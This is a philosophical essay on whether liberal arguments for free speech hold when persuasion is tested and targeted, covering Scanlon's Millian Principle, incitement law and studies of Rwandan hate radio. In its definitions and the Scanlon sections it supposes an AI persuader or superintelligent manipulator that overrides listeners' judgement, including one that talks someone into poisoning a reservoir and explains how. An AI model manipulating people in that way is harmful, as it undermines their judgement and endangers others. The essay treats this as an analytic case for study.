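# Free speech and optimised persuasion: whether the liberal case for unrestricted expression holds when persuasion can be engineered

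## What a free speech principle protects

Freedom of speech is the freedom to say what one thinks to other people, and to hear what they think, without coercive interference. Political philosophers hardly dispute that the law should protect it, but they disagree about why and how far, particularly when speech leads somebody to do harm. Liberal arguments for protecting speech even then rely heavily on the idea that listeners think over what they hear and are responsible for what they do next. Persuaders in earlier centuries worked largely by guesswork. Today a company or political campaign can write a message in many versions, measure which ones move people, and show each person the version most likely to work. A language model can write the versions and also converse with each person. Whether the liberal arguments still hold depends on their assumptions about listeners and speakers.

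A free speech principle, in the sense used here, protects expression from restriction even where it causes harm that would justify restricting other conduct. In *A theory of freedom of expression*, first published in 1972, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2003) observes that any very strong doctrine of free expression shields some acts whose harms would normally justify legal sanctions. A city may close a workshop whose fumes make the neighbours ill, but the doctrine may forbid it to close a newspaper that persuades its readers to do the neighbours just as much harm. A rule that protected only harmless speech would add little to the ordinary presumption that the state leaves harmless conduct alone. But protecting harmful speech makes the doctrine look irrational, and Scanlon took answering that charge to be the main task of a philosophical defence.

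The tension between protecting speech and preventing harm is older than Scanlon's essay. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends complete liberty to contradict any opinion, but it also contains his harm principle, which permits power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. Speech can damage, defame and wound, as Lang (2018) points out in *Free Speech and Liberal Community*, so it seems to fall under the harm principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* interprets Mill as having seen this and given speech its own chapter because he was making a partial exception for it.

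Nobody in the philosophical debate, including defenders of the strong doctrine, thinks every utterance should be protected, and the state may punish threats, bribes and libel without much controversy. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer asks first whether the principle covers the speech, which it does not in the case of a threat, and then whether the harm is grave enough to justify restricting speech that is covered. Many scholars think political hate speech is covered but unprotected. Leslie Kendrick, another legal theorist, goes further and argues that a right can count as a right to free speech without protecting harmful speech, since nobody expects religious liberty to protect harmful conduct. Her point makes Scanlon's puzzle less pressing but does not remove it, because most theories of free speech do protect a good deal of harmful persuasion, and their defenders need to explain why.

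### Four defences and what they take for granted

The defence from truth starts with human fallibility. Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be wrong about it. The opinion may be true, or may hold the part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even a wholly true belief becomes a prejudice if nobody contests it, and its holders forget its grounds and eventually its meaning. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote of "free trade in ideas" in a 1919 dissent, which Teaching American History's *Abrams v. United States* reprints. Later writers speak of a marketplace of ideas, claiming that open competition among opinions tends to favour true ones. Mill thought ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. He relied instead on people's ability to correct their mistakes through experience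 and discussion, provided that the means of correction remain available. So the defence works only if counterarguments reach mistaken people in time and have some power to persuade them. Mill withdrew the protection when there was no time for correction. He held that a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish a speaker who says so to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house.

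In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government*, Alexander Meiklejohn (1948) derived freedom of speech from democracy. Citizens who govern themselves must judge for themselves which proposals are unwise or dangerous, so nobody may keep a proposal from them on those grounds. His model was the town meeting. He places the meeting's interest in "the minds of the hearers" and asks only that "everything worth saying shall be said" (reproduced in USC's *Readings for Tools 1*). If twenty like-minded citizens have formed a party and one of them has read out their argument, the moderator need not let the other nineteen read it again. Meiklejohn thus assumed that voters can understand what they are voting on, and that the supply of speech is small enough for someone to keep repetition from crowding out the rest. He also warned that Americans, who had grown expert at managing measurable forces,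 including psychological ones, might try the same skill on one another, yet "the manipulation of men is the destruction of self-government". His theory covers less than the other three. According to Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU), critics complain that it undervalues art and other expression unrelated to politics.

Autonomy, a person's authority over their own beliefs and choices, supports free speech for both listeners and speakers. A state that decides which arguments adults may hear treats them like children. An influential version of this argument, in Scanlon's 1972 essay, rests on what a person can accept while still regarding themselves as the judge of what to believe. It assumes that listeners can weigh what they hear and that the speech gives them something to weigh. For speakers, the legal scholar Thomas Emerson argued in a 1963 article, which USC also excerpts, that people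 develop their minds by forming beliefs, and that beliefs they may not express count for little. His argument assumes that speech comes from people who have minds to develop and convictions to express. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher, combines the two arguments by treating sincere exchange as a condition of thinking at all, and therefore does not extend the protection to lies. By 1978 Scanlon had complicated his listener-based theory, partly because fraudulent information can damage the very interests that listeners have in hearing others, and Godfrey-Smith (2026) says Scanlon has mostly disowned the 1972 paper.

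The argument for free speech from distrust of censors doesn't require a high opinion of speech or of those who hear it. Its defenders point to governments that have used bans on dangerous sedition to suppress legitimate protest against a war, and they expect any official with the power to silence harmful speech to eventually use it against critics. Joshua Cohen, a political philosopher, calls such views "minimalist" because they give no reason why a perfectly trustworthy government should respect free speech. They depend on comparing the damage officials would do by choosing what people hear with the damage speakers do when left alone. For most of modern history that comparison was easy, because no private speaker could command a population's attention as a state could.

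Many theorists hold several of these defences at once. If something weakens one defence, the same speech may still have a claim to protection under another.

### Moral principle, legal right and platform rule

People use "free speech" to mean three things, which can differ in practice. The first is a moral principle about which reasons can justify stopping someone from speaking. The second is a legal right that courts in a particular country enforce against the state. The third is a private company's rules for what users may post on its service and what the service will show them.

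The law can protect less speech than people have a moral right to, or more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Some countries exclude blasphemy from their speech protections, and most liberals would say that those laws protect too little. In the United States, the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, protects a great deal of racist advocacy. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, instead endorses legal restrictions on advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Legislators who think racists have no moral right to their propaganda might still support the American position, because they fear what later officials would do with the power to ban such speech.

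A ban on a new form of persuasion can be unjustified even if that speech has no moral claim to protection. The government must still show that the speaker can fairly be made to bear the penalty, that the ban will not frighten too many other people out of saying legitimate things, and that counterspeech, answering the harmful speech with more speech, would not be enough.

When a video service removes a clip or ranks it where nobody will see it, no state has acted, so it is less clear whether a free speech principle applies. On one view, the company has the same freedom as a newspaper editor and could turn its service into a forum for Buddhists. Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, argues instead that the largest social media services have become public forums, and that their owners owe users the neutrality a state owes citizens. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar, replaces the two-sided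 model of speaker and state with a triangle of speakers, governments and intermediaries, which fits companies that govern speech without being governments. Mill would probably have thought that a free speech principle covers platforms' decisions. Lang stresses that he feared social tyranny as much as state tyranny, because social tyranny leaves fewer means of escape. But a moral duty on a platform does not by itself justify a law enforcing it, and someone can support strict content rules while denying that the state has any authority to write them.

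### Optimised persuasion and five cases

Optimised persuasion is persuasive content produced by a process that measures the content's effect on people and increases it, whether by generating, testing, selecting or targeting. In its simplest form, someone writes several versions of a message, shows each to a sample of people, records what they do, and sends the most effective version to everyone else. A preacher who watches the faces in the front row does something similar on a small scale, so the boundary is one of degree. It depends on how precisely the process measures the effect, how many versions it can try, and how fast it acts on the result. The content need not be false or the method underhand, and testing might well show that a clear and accurate argument works best.

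Five cases mark out the range, from no optimisation at all to as much as anyone can imagine.

The classic arguments for free speech were made with the *pamphleteer* in mind, and the *Abrams* case involved a real one. In the summer of 1918, Jacob Abrams, a Russian immigrant in New York, and his associates printed some five thousand leaflets in English and Yiddish that denounced the American military expedition to Russia and called for a general strike. They threw some from a window and passed the rest around in secret, with no way of learning who read them or how those readers responded. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions, which carried sentences of up to twenty years. Holmes dissented, seeing no immediate danger in a "silly leaflet by an unknown man". He thought that free trade in ideas was the best test of truth, but he also thought that this particular leaflet was feeble. He would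 have protected even opinions that people believe to be "fraught with death", though only while there was time to answer them. It is hard to tell from this case how much of his reassurance came from the principle and how much from the leaflet's feebleness.

In an advertising campaign, the persuader has money and feedback, and can learn which words persuade which groups before most of the audience has seen any of them.

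An *engagement-driven feed* is a ranked stream of content that software chooses by predicting what will keep each user clicking, watching or replying. It differs from an advertising campaign in aim as well as precision, because the software selects for continued use, and any shift in what people believe may be an unintended by-product. The feed therefore fits the definition of optimised persuasion a little awkwardly, since the effect it measures and increases is attention.

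An *AI persuader* is a present-day language model that someone has instructed or trained to change a person's attitude or behaviour in conversation. Unlike the feed, which picks from what other people have written, it writes its own words and can answer one listener's objections as they come up.

The *superintelligent manipulator* is an imagined system far better than any human at moving people to chosen beliefs and acts through communication alone. It is so much more skilled than the AI persuader that listeners can no longer be relied on to resist it. It serves as a limiting case, like a frictionless plane in mechanics. If a defence of free speech holds even for this system, it does not depend on persuaders being weak. A defence that fails here must have relied on some fact about ordinary speakers and listeners, and the next question is how far that fact is still true.

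The question is which assumptions behind the four defences fail, in which of the five cases, and what follows if they do. The answer may differ between the imagined limit and systems already in use. Listeners' ability to weigh what they hear might fail against a superintelligent manipulator but hold up well against every feed and chatbot now running. Neither answer settles what a government may restrict. Even if that ability fails against a weaker system, the case for distrusting censors could still be strong enough to rule out a ban.

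## Why persuading someone is held to differ from causing their act

Someone who pushes a man through a shop window has broken the window, and nobody would blame the man. If they instead persuade him to break it, most people would say that he broke it, and many would blame only him. Scanlon built his 1972 defence of free speech on that difference. In *Autonomy, Freedom of Speech and Mental Contamination*, Moles Velazquez (2007) finds two arguments that Scanlon's essay does not clearly separate. One concerns who is responsible for harm that follows persuasion, and the other concerns what powers a legitimate government can have.

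1. An adult in full possession of their faculties who acts on reasons taken from another person's speech acts on their own judgement that those reasons are good enough.
2. That judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution, so the listener is responsible for the resulting harm and the speaker is not.
3. A legitimate government has only those powers that citizens could recognise while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
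4. People who regard themselves in this way must see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They could not let a government choose which reasons reach them in order to keep them from bad conclusions.
5. So a government may not restrict speech on the ground that it would persuade people, even if it would persuade them to do harm.

Scanlon called the conclusion the Millian Principle. It excludes two kinds of harm from any part of a justification for legally restricting acts of expression, even when the harms would not occur without those acts. Clause (a) covers harms to individuals that consist in their coming to have false beliefs because of the expression. Clause (b) covers the harmful consequences of acts that people perform because of the expression, where the connection "consists merely in the fact" that the expression led them to believe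 those acts worth performing, or increased their tendency to believe it.

The principle rules out only certain reasons for restricting speech. Police may move a speaker who is blocking traffic, because the traffic jam does not depend on anyone being persuaded. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* list other speech that Scanlon meant to leave open to restriction, including a shout that starts an avalanche, a threat, a defamatory claim and an order given as part of a criminal conspiracy. The notes also describe his notion of autonomy as weak. A citizen can be autonomous in this sense while the state forces them to obey the law, but the state may not control what they hear so that they never doubt whether the law deserves obedience.

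The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this concern for listeners with the example of a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead, so the people with the most serious complaint are living adults who might have read the book and made up their own minds. They could make the same complaint if the book had no human author.

### The recipe and the propaganda

Scanlon compares two people whose words lead to the same number of deaths. One is an inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas at home and hands out the recipe. The other is a propagandist who writes so effectively that readers go out and kill. Scanlon would let the state stop the inventor, but he would not accept what the readers came to believe as a reason to stop the propagandist.

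He treats them differently because the recipe gives people the means to do "what they wanted to do anyway", while the propaganda gives them what they take to be good reasons for killing, and they act on those reasons. Citizens remain free to consider whether mass murder is justified if the recipe is banned, but banning the propaganda works by stopping them from considering one side of that question, which is the power that autonomous citizens could not hand over.

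The responsibility argument does little to explain why the inventor and the propagandist should be treated differently. Nobody dies of the recipe until a reader decides to use it, so the deaths also depend on an adult's judgement. If that judgement clears the propagandist of responsibility, it ought to clear the inventor too. Moles Velazquez notes that the same reasoning would excuse gun sellers and junk-food companies, since their customers also decide for themselves. Scanlon confined the reasoning to speech, but the idea of supersession doesn't require that limit. The difference between the inventor and the propagandist therefore has to come from the legitimacy argument, which concerns what the government would be taking away from citizens.

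Even that version needs a clear line between giving someone reasons to act and giving them the means. Scanlon thought ordinary views about legal responsibility supported one. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes raise the case of someone who tells a robber that a certain bank has poor security. The information is both a reason to choose that bank and a means of robbing it. The notes also question whether the adviser in a robbery is less responsible than the driver of the getaway car. They suggest that the line might run between pointing out reasons a person already has and changing those reasons, as a threat or a bribe does. That distinction deals with threats and bribes, but it doesn't settle whether the tip about security counts as a reason or a means.

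The distinction still has some practical use, even though its boundary is unclear. An AI persuader might talk someone into wanting to poison a reservoir and then explain how to do it. On Scanlon's view, the state could forbid the explanation without claiming any authority over the earlier argument.

### Children, subordinates and outmatched adults

Scanlon made exceptions to the rule that a listener's judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution. They cover a child, a person of diminished capacity and a subordinate acting under the speaker's orders. The child and the impaired adult cannot weigh reasons well enough to take the decision over from the speaker. The subordinate may be able to weigh them well, but acts on the speaker's authority. A further possibility is a false shout of "fire" in a crowded theatre, where competent adults under nobody's command panic and do not stop to think.

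A very large gap in ability between persuader and listener may also make the persuader responsible for what the listener does. A seven-year-old can follow an argument, but she cannot notice which facts an adult has left out or think of the questions a more experienced person would ask. An adult talking to a superintelligent manipulator would be in much the same position, probably without knowing it. If the child's weakness makes the adult speaker responsible, it seems arbitrary to ignore an equal weakness in an adult listener.

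Moles Velazquez offers a way to defend this without treating adults as children. Psychologists have found that competent people let irrelevant numbers anchor their estimates and judge the same option differently when it is worded differently. He argues that Scanlon failed to distinguish the content of speech from the mental processes it sets off. Citizens could reasonably reject a government that told them what to conclude, but they would have less reason to reject one that neutralised influences outside their control to help them judge independently. Ulysses remained his own master when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. Scanlon accepted voluntary arrangements of that kind, but he denied that the state could impose them without consent as part of its normal powers.

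There are good reasons for keeping the gap between speaker and listener off the list. A child cannot weigh reasons well whoever offers them, but an adult can still weigh them when the speaker is cleverer. Large gaps are also common, and they are often why listening is worthwhile. Patients consult doctors because doctors know far more than they do. A rule that protected speakers less as the gap grew would give the least protection to some of the people most worth hearing. And while a parent can judge better than a child, officials could not judge what a superintelligent manipulator was doing any better than the public could if it outclassed them too.

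These objections count against an exception based on superior ability alone. They have less force against a narrower exception for a persuader who could have led the same listener to the opposite act just as easily. The listener still goes through a process of judgement in that case, but it no longer determines which act takes place, so it is hard to see in what sense it "supersedes" the persuasion. Ordinary persuaders rarely have this power over grave decisions, because even a brilliant barrister finds it harder to convince a jury when the evidence points the other way.

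Some patients come close to this position, since a dishonest doctor could talk them into or out of an operation. The law already treats this relationship as special, and the MIT OpenCourseWare notes list practising medicine without a licence among the kinds of speech that are clearly unprotected. There is therefore some precedent for protecting competent adults who depend on a speaker they cannot check. But a doctor's legal duties apply to dealings with patients, and the same doctor may write a wrong-headed newspaper column about medicine. The precedent supports an exception for the imagined extreme case more readily than a general power over persuasive speech. Experiments, rather than Scanlon's argument, would have to show whether any present system could persuade people either way.

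### Readers who act at a known rate

A campaign that has tested its message can estimate how many readers will act on it, which Abrams could not do for his leaflets. If trials show that one reader in a thousand will respond to a message by vandalising an office, a sender who posts it to a million people can expect about a thousand acts of vandalism. It may seem odd to say that each of those thousand readers made an independent judgement when the sender could predict the approximate total in advance.

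But people can be predictable and still use their judgement. A mathematics teacher can predict that nearly everyone in the class will accept a sound proof, and the pupils accept it because they understand it. The sender does not know which readers will act. The numbers are consistent with each vandal having read the message, thought it over and found it convincing.

If the sender knows what share of readers will act on a message, it is harder to claim that the readers' judgement removes the sender's responsibility. Moles Velazquez takes Scanlon to hold that responsibility for a belief cannot be shared, so if the believer is responsible, the speaker is not. But we can consistently hold a thousand vandals fully responsible for what they did and also blame the person who knowingly prompted them to do it. The nerve gas inventor can be blamed in the same way if he can expect a few of those who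 take his recipe to use it. The law of incitement already holds some persuaders responsible for what they urge others to do.

Whoever is to blame, Scanlon can reply that a ban on the message would also keep it from the other 999,000 readers, who would have considered it and left the office alone. Because a few readers would accept the case, the government would be deciding for everyone that they should not hear it. Premises 3 and 4 rule that out, however accurately anyone can predict who those few will be. So predictability weakens the argument from responsibility but leaves the argument from legitimacy mostly intact.

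Testing creates a different difficulty when it compares several versions of a message. Suppose two versions give the same reasons, but one leads one reader in a thousand to act and the other leads three. In a mailing of a million, the more effective version produces two thousand extra acts, and the reasons alone cannot explain the difference. That version may be clearer, so that more readers understand the argument and judge it as they usually would. Or it may arrive late at night, when people are tired, or have an alarming photograph at the top.

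Clause (b) appears to protect the message either way, unless one reads a great deal into the word "merely". In both cases the readers came to believe that the act was worth performing, and the clause does not distinguish between ways of coming to believe it. But the argument for the clause covered only speech that moves people by pointing out what they take to be good reasons. The Millian Principle therefore protects more than its premises can support, including messages that spread a belief by some means other than the listener's assessment of reasons. Philosophers disagree about which of those means amount to manipulation.

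### Strauss, Brison and Scanlon's change of mind

In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, the legal scholar David Strauss (1991) offered American lawyers a principle similar to Scanlon's. His persuasion principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, forbids the government to suppress speech on the ground that it is likely to persuade people to do something "that the government considers harmful". Like Scanlon, Strauss bases his principle on autonomy, but he allows the government to override it if the consequences of following it would be too severe. He also concedes that it has a libertarian bias, because it counts wrongs that governments do to listeners but gives too little weight to comparable wrongs by private parties.

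A censor interferes with people's reasoning by hiding an argument from them, and a private persuader can interfere with it by exploiting a known weakness in how they think. A principle that counts only the censor's interference will let the persuader damage the same reasoning it protects from the state. Lying is the familiar example of private interference. According to *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006), theories of free speech based on autonomy tend to support government restrictions on deception, at least where the restrictions preserve the autonomy of the people who would be deceived. Clause (a) of the Millian Principle weighs against such restrictions because it excludes false belief from the harms that could justify them.

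Other critics doubt that autonomy can justify a special rule for speech. The philosopher Susan Brison, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, asked in 1998 why autonomy should rule out interference with speech but not with other activities. A law requiring seat belts also overrides an adult's judgement, and few people think it makes the government illegitimate. Scanlon could answer that the seat-belt law controls conduct and leaves the driver free to think it foolish. But people always make up their minds with incomplete information, as observed in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, and are still autonomous. A further argument is needed to show that removing one more message by law would end their autonomy. According to the notes, Scanlon objects to the state's justification for removing the message, whatever the effect on any particular listener.

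Shiffrin, in *A thinker-based approach to freedom of speech*, criticises many autonomy theories for favouring either the speaker or the listener and neglecting the other. Joshua Cohen thinks autonomy is too broad a concept to explain what freedom of expression protects. In his own theory, he weighs several interests against one another and defends strong protections partly by appealing to general facts about politics, such as the tendency of powerful people to use whatever means they have to avoid criticism.

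Scanlon came to agree with much of this. In 1978 he raised doubts about his principle over fraud and over the ban on television cigarette advertising. The ban is a harder case for the principle, because a cigarette advertisement can persuade people to smoke without telling them anything false. He also asked why a society should have to bear unlimited harm so long as it was of the kinds his principle named. Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, called his appeal to autonomy a mistake and headed one passage, which he labelled a rant, "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" People use the word for a capacity to make good decisions, for a liberty to be left alone and for responsibility for one's own beliefs. He had meant responsibility, but he now thought the argument was "implausibly broad" even in that sense.

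He replaced autonomy with three groups of interests. As participants, people have an interest in access to means of expression, for politics but also for art, religion, science and sex. As audiences, they have an interest in hearing information and opinion on these subjects. As third parties, they benefit from living in a society where other people can speak and listen, with a healthy politics and a lively culture. Whether a regulation is acceptable depends on which of these interests it affects, how much they matter, and whether it threatens or protects them. A law against false advertising can be acceptable because it may help the audience decide what to buy.

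For political speech, Scanlon kept his old conclusion that a government may not restrict public discourse on the grounds that citizens might form false beliefs from it. He now argued that citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, which a government with this power would clearly threaten. He had earlier used the claim that listeners are responsible for their own beliefs as a premise, but now treated it as a conclusion about which legal arrangements best protect speakers and hearers.

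The change makes his theory more flexible but also more dependent on facts. The 1972 argument was meant to hold whatever the facts about persuasion, an improvement on Mill's defence, which depends on predictions about how censorship affects knowledge. Under the later theory, someone who wants to restrict a form of optimised persuasion can argue that it leaves audiences in a worse position to decide what to think. They must also show that officials could enforce the restriction without threatening the audience's interest in being able to decide well. Both claims need evidence, and the evidence might support restricting a sales technique but rule out the same restriction in an election.

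### Godfrey-Smith's lighter version

Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon gave up too much. He keeps the idea that making up one's mind has a special status, and that speech deserves protection because of its part in that process. He drops the Kantian theory of what rational agents could agree to and treats autonomy more modestly, as a freedom from interference that people can value. He also applies the idea beyond the state, to social norms and the rules of universities and other institutions.

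His version starts by defining a domain of speech that does not interfere with anyone, where interference means attempted coercion or constraint. Threatening someone or drowning out a lecture counts as interference, but making a civil argument does not. People should tolerate speech inside the domain, and they may interfere with those who try to suppress it. Speech inside the domain may aim to be effective, provided it works "in a way that leaves receiver choice intact".

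A superintelligent manipulator would test that proviso. It would not need to threaten or silence anyone, so it would not interfere in the obvious sense, but its listeners' choices might only appear intact. Godfrey-Smith does not discuss such a system, but he describes the link between open discussion and individual belief formation as instrumental, and he accepts that such a link can be generally reliable and still fail in some settings. Where it fails, his reason for protecting speech no longer applies. His theory is therefore less absolute than Scanlon's original, and he concedes that it is hard for him to rule out weighing the harms of speech altogether. He resists weighing them case by case, partly from temperament and partly because he does not much trust the people who would do it.

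He also accepts special rules in some settings. Commercial speech must meet a stricter standard of honesty, and a court or an election may need fixed procedures for presenting information. But he opposes coercing people for honest errors, because everyone, including the authorities, is "groping forward" on difficult questions. He is less sure about deliberate disinformation. When asked, he said that perhaps he would not oppose a ban if a method could reliably detect insincerity, because disinformation undermines the trust that makes discussion worth protecting. In practice he calls a ban "a bad path", since insincerity in politics is hard to detect and the bodies that would judge it often have their own interests.

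Optimised persuasion can be easier to detect than insincerity. Testing and targeting tend to leave records of which versions a campaign tried, who received them and how well they worked, whereas insincerity may leave no trace outside the speaker's head. An investigator could establish that a campaign chose a message because it worked best on frightened people, without deciding whether the campaign believed it. But the records would not show whether fear had helped those people notice a real danger or had stopped them thinking about it, and an official with interests of their own would still have to decide.

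## Incitement, and small probabilities across large audiences

Liberal theorists have long accepted that the state may punish a speaker who incites an angry crowd against someone. The standard example, from the third chapter of *On Liberty*, is a speaker who tells an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor. Mill treats handing the mob a placard with that message the same way, but he would protect the same opinion in a newspaper. Expressing it outside the house can be punishable even if it is true, because the audience is already angry and within reach of the corn dealer.

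The modern American test for incitement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm, where twelve hooded figures, some armed, burned a cross. The leader said on film that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Only the participants and the news crew heard him in person, but a local station and a national network later broadcast parts of the film. Ohio's courts fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the statute punished "mere advocacy".

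Under the *Brandenburg* test, a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to" producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Courts read "directed to" as requiring intent. The Klan leader's threat was conditional and had no date, and nobody at the farm was about to attack anyone. The justices contrasted abstract teaching that violence is justified with "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action". In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court held that recklessness is enough to punish a threat, but repeated that incitement requires intent.

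When harm is imminent, it is too late for counterspeech, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Mill's exception in the same way. Listeners also have no time for second thoughts, which weakens the claim that their own judgement overrides the speaker's contribution to the act. A short gap between the words and the act also makes it easier for a court to connect the two.

But time is useful only if someone uses it to reply. Someone who disagrees with a newspaper article will probably see it within a week, whereas a private message can stay on a phone for a month without any opponent knowing it exists. A test based only on elapsed time will still count that month as a chance for discussion.

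### One reader in a hundred thousand

Suppose a message claims that phone masts are making children ill, and that it moves one reader in 100,000 to burn down a mast, someone who would otherwise have left it alone. Call that probability *p*. Each reader does nothing with probability 1 − *p*. If *N* readers decide independently, the chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one fire is

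1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is small this is very close to 1 − e^(−*pN*), where *pN* is the expected number of arsonists.

| Readers | Expected arsonists | Chance of at least one fire |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 70,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 5 | 99% |

If each of half a million readers has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a fire, at least one fire is almost certain. Yet a sender who knew one of those readers personally would be right to expect that reader not to start one.

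The formula is only a rough guide, because readers affect one another. If the first fire encourages others, the expected number goes up. If readers tend to act together or not at all, fires come in clusters, and the chance of at least one is lower than the table gives for the same expected number.

It is hard to say whether such a message is "likely" to produce lawless action, because the answer depends on whether we consider each listener separately or the whole audience. No single listener is likely to act, but judging each one separately would probably also clear the speaker outside the corn dealer's house. In a mob of 200, there is an even chance that somebody throws a stone if each member is about 0.35% likely to do so, so the classic case already relied on combining small probabilities. The message about phone masts, with the same wording throughout, becomes likely to produce lawless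 action once it has around 70,000 readers, and the sender may not control how many people forward it.

Imminence is no easier to apply. One reader might act within the hour, but the fires would be spread over weeks, and in that time anyone could publish a rebuttal. But the rebuttal would have to reach the five people who will act, and nobody knows who they are. *Brandenburg* probably protects the message, since its sender has urged no crime and set no time for one. That outcome seems right if the sender is a mistaken parent with a large following, but it is harder to accept if the sender is a professional campaign that expects the fires.

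### Choosing words by their results

Testing can raise *p* without anyone writing a more violent sentence. Suppose a campaign tests a hundred versions of the phone-mast message and keeps the one that brings in the most sign-ups. The average version moves one reader in 100,000 to arson, and the winning version moves five. Sent to 50,000 people, the average version has a 39% chance of causing at least one fire, and the winning version has a 92% chance. The only difference might be an added claim that the council knows about the sick children and has decided to do nothing.

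The campaign could not have selected messages for arson directly, because arson is too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size. A test on 10,000 readers would lead to 0.1 fires on average. Even if no fires followed, the true rate could, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as three in 10,000, which would mean 150 fires among half a million readers. A trial with no fires is therefore weak evidence that the message is safe. The campaign can measure sign-ups, donations or replies instead. Selecting for those raises the risk of violence only if whatever makes many people respond also makes a few of them dangerous, which is plausible for anger but has to be shown for each metric.

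A court looking for intent would find a person who wanted more sign-ups. If software picked the winning version, perhaps nobody at the campaign read it before it went out, and the best evidence of intent might be the choice of metric. Someone who ranked messages by how many attacks followed them would plainly intend attacks, whatever the messages said. Ranking them by sign-ups, with no reason to connect sign-ups with arson, is at most careless. The case is harder if the campaign learns of three fires after its first mailing and sends the same version again. It still wants only sign-ups, but it now knows roughly what else will happen. Ordinary moral judgement treats that knowledge as close to intent, while the *Brandenburg* test seems to require that the sender intend the fires.

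The law could drop the requirement of intent and punish recklessness or negligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some legal theorists accept that careless speech does harm but still want speech crimes to require specific intent, so that people with legitimate things to say have some room for error and do not silence themselves out of caution.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis died. The radio station RTLM, which had close ties to the organisers, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged their extermination. It also told listeners that killers would go unpunished and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. An international tribunal later convicted the station's cofounders.

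In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tried to measure how much of the violence RTLM caused. He used radio engineers' software to predict reception in 1,065 villages, then compared villages in the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hilltop happened to block the signal. Simply comparing villages that could hear RTLM with those that could not would have been misleading, because its owners may have placed the transmitters where they expected support. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised militia violence and 432,000 for individual violence.

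Full radio coverage was associated with 62 to 69% more prosecutions than no coverage. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the station. He estimates that its broadcasts led 6,000 people to join militias in the villages that received them, and another 16,000 indirectly, through the influence of neighbouring villages. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, had no significant effect, so radio reception alone does not seem to explain the result.

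The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio started most of the killing or recruited most of the killers. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* he notes that the genocide was nationwide, but the station probably didn't reach the whole country. The violence began at different times in different regions, in a pattern that matches none of the four broadcast ranges he considered. The mountainous prefectures, where reception should have been poor, were among the first to see killing. The tribunal's judgment lists about ten occasions when RTLM named people or places that killers then attacked, and Straus points out that even twenty times that number would be a tiny share of the attacks. He concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" effect, mainly by helping local hardliners who were already recruiting people face to face. After the new estimate appeared, he still wrote of "conditional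 and marginal effects" in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

The two accounts are closer than they look. An estimate that radio caused 10% of participation leaves 90% to other causes, and Yanagizawa-Drott's finding about neighbouring villages fits Straus's picture of local organisers who heard the radio and then recruited others. Straus's evidence on timing concerns where the killing began, whereas the prosecution data measure how many people eventually joined in. Yanagizawa-Drott had better information about the radio's range, because Straus had no exact map and worked from hypothetical ones. But no such estimate can show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, discussing an earlier version of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, made this point in defence of Straus's claim that the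 messages mattered only in a wider context of violence.

Danning (2018), who worked for an American free-speech organisation, challenges Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate more directly in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* Danning objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rural Africans often carried radios to the fields or gathered where the signal was good, and one Rwandan militia member spent his mornings on a shop roof with a radio at his ear, then came down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also found that adding reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of prosecutions in villages left out of the calculation. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because random errors in measuring who listened would normally make a real effect look smaller. It would be stronger if the errors varied with the terrain,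 as Danning thinks they might. The failure to improve predictions lowers confidence in the estimate, although a real but modest effect can be of little use for predicting what happened in one village.

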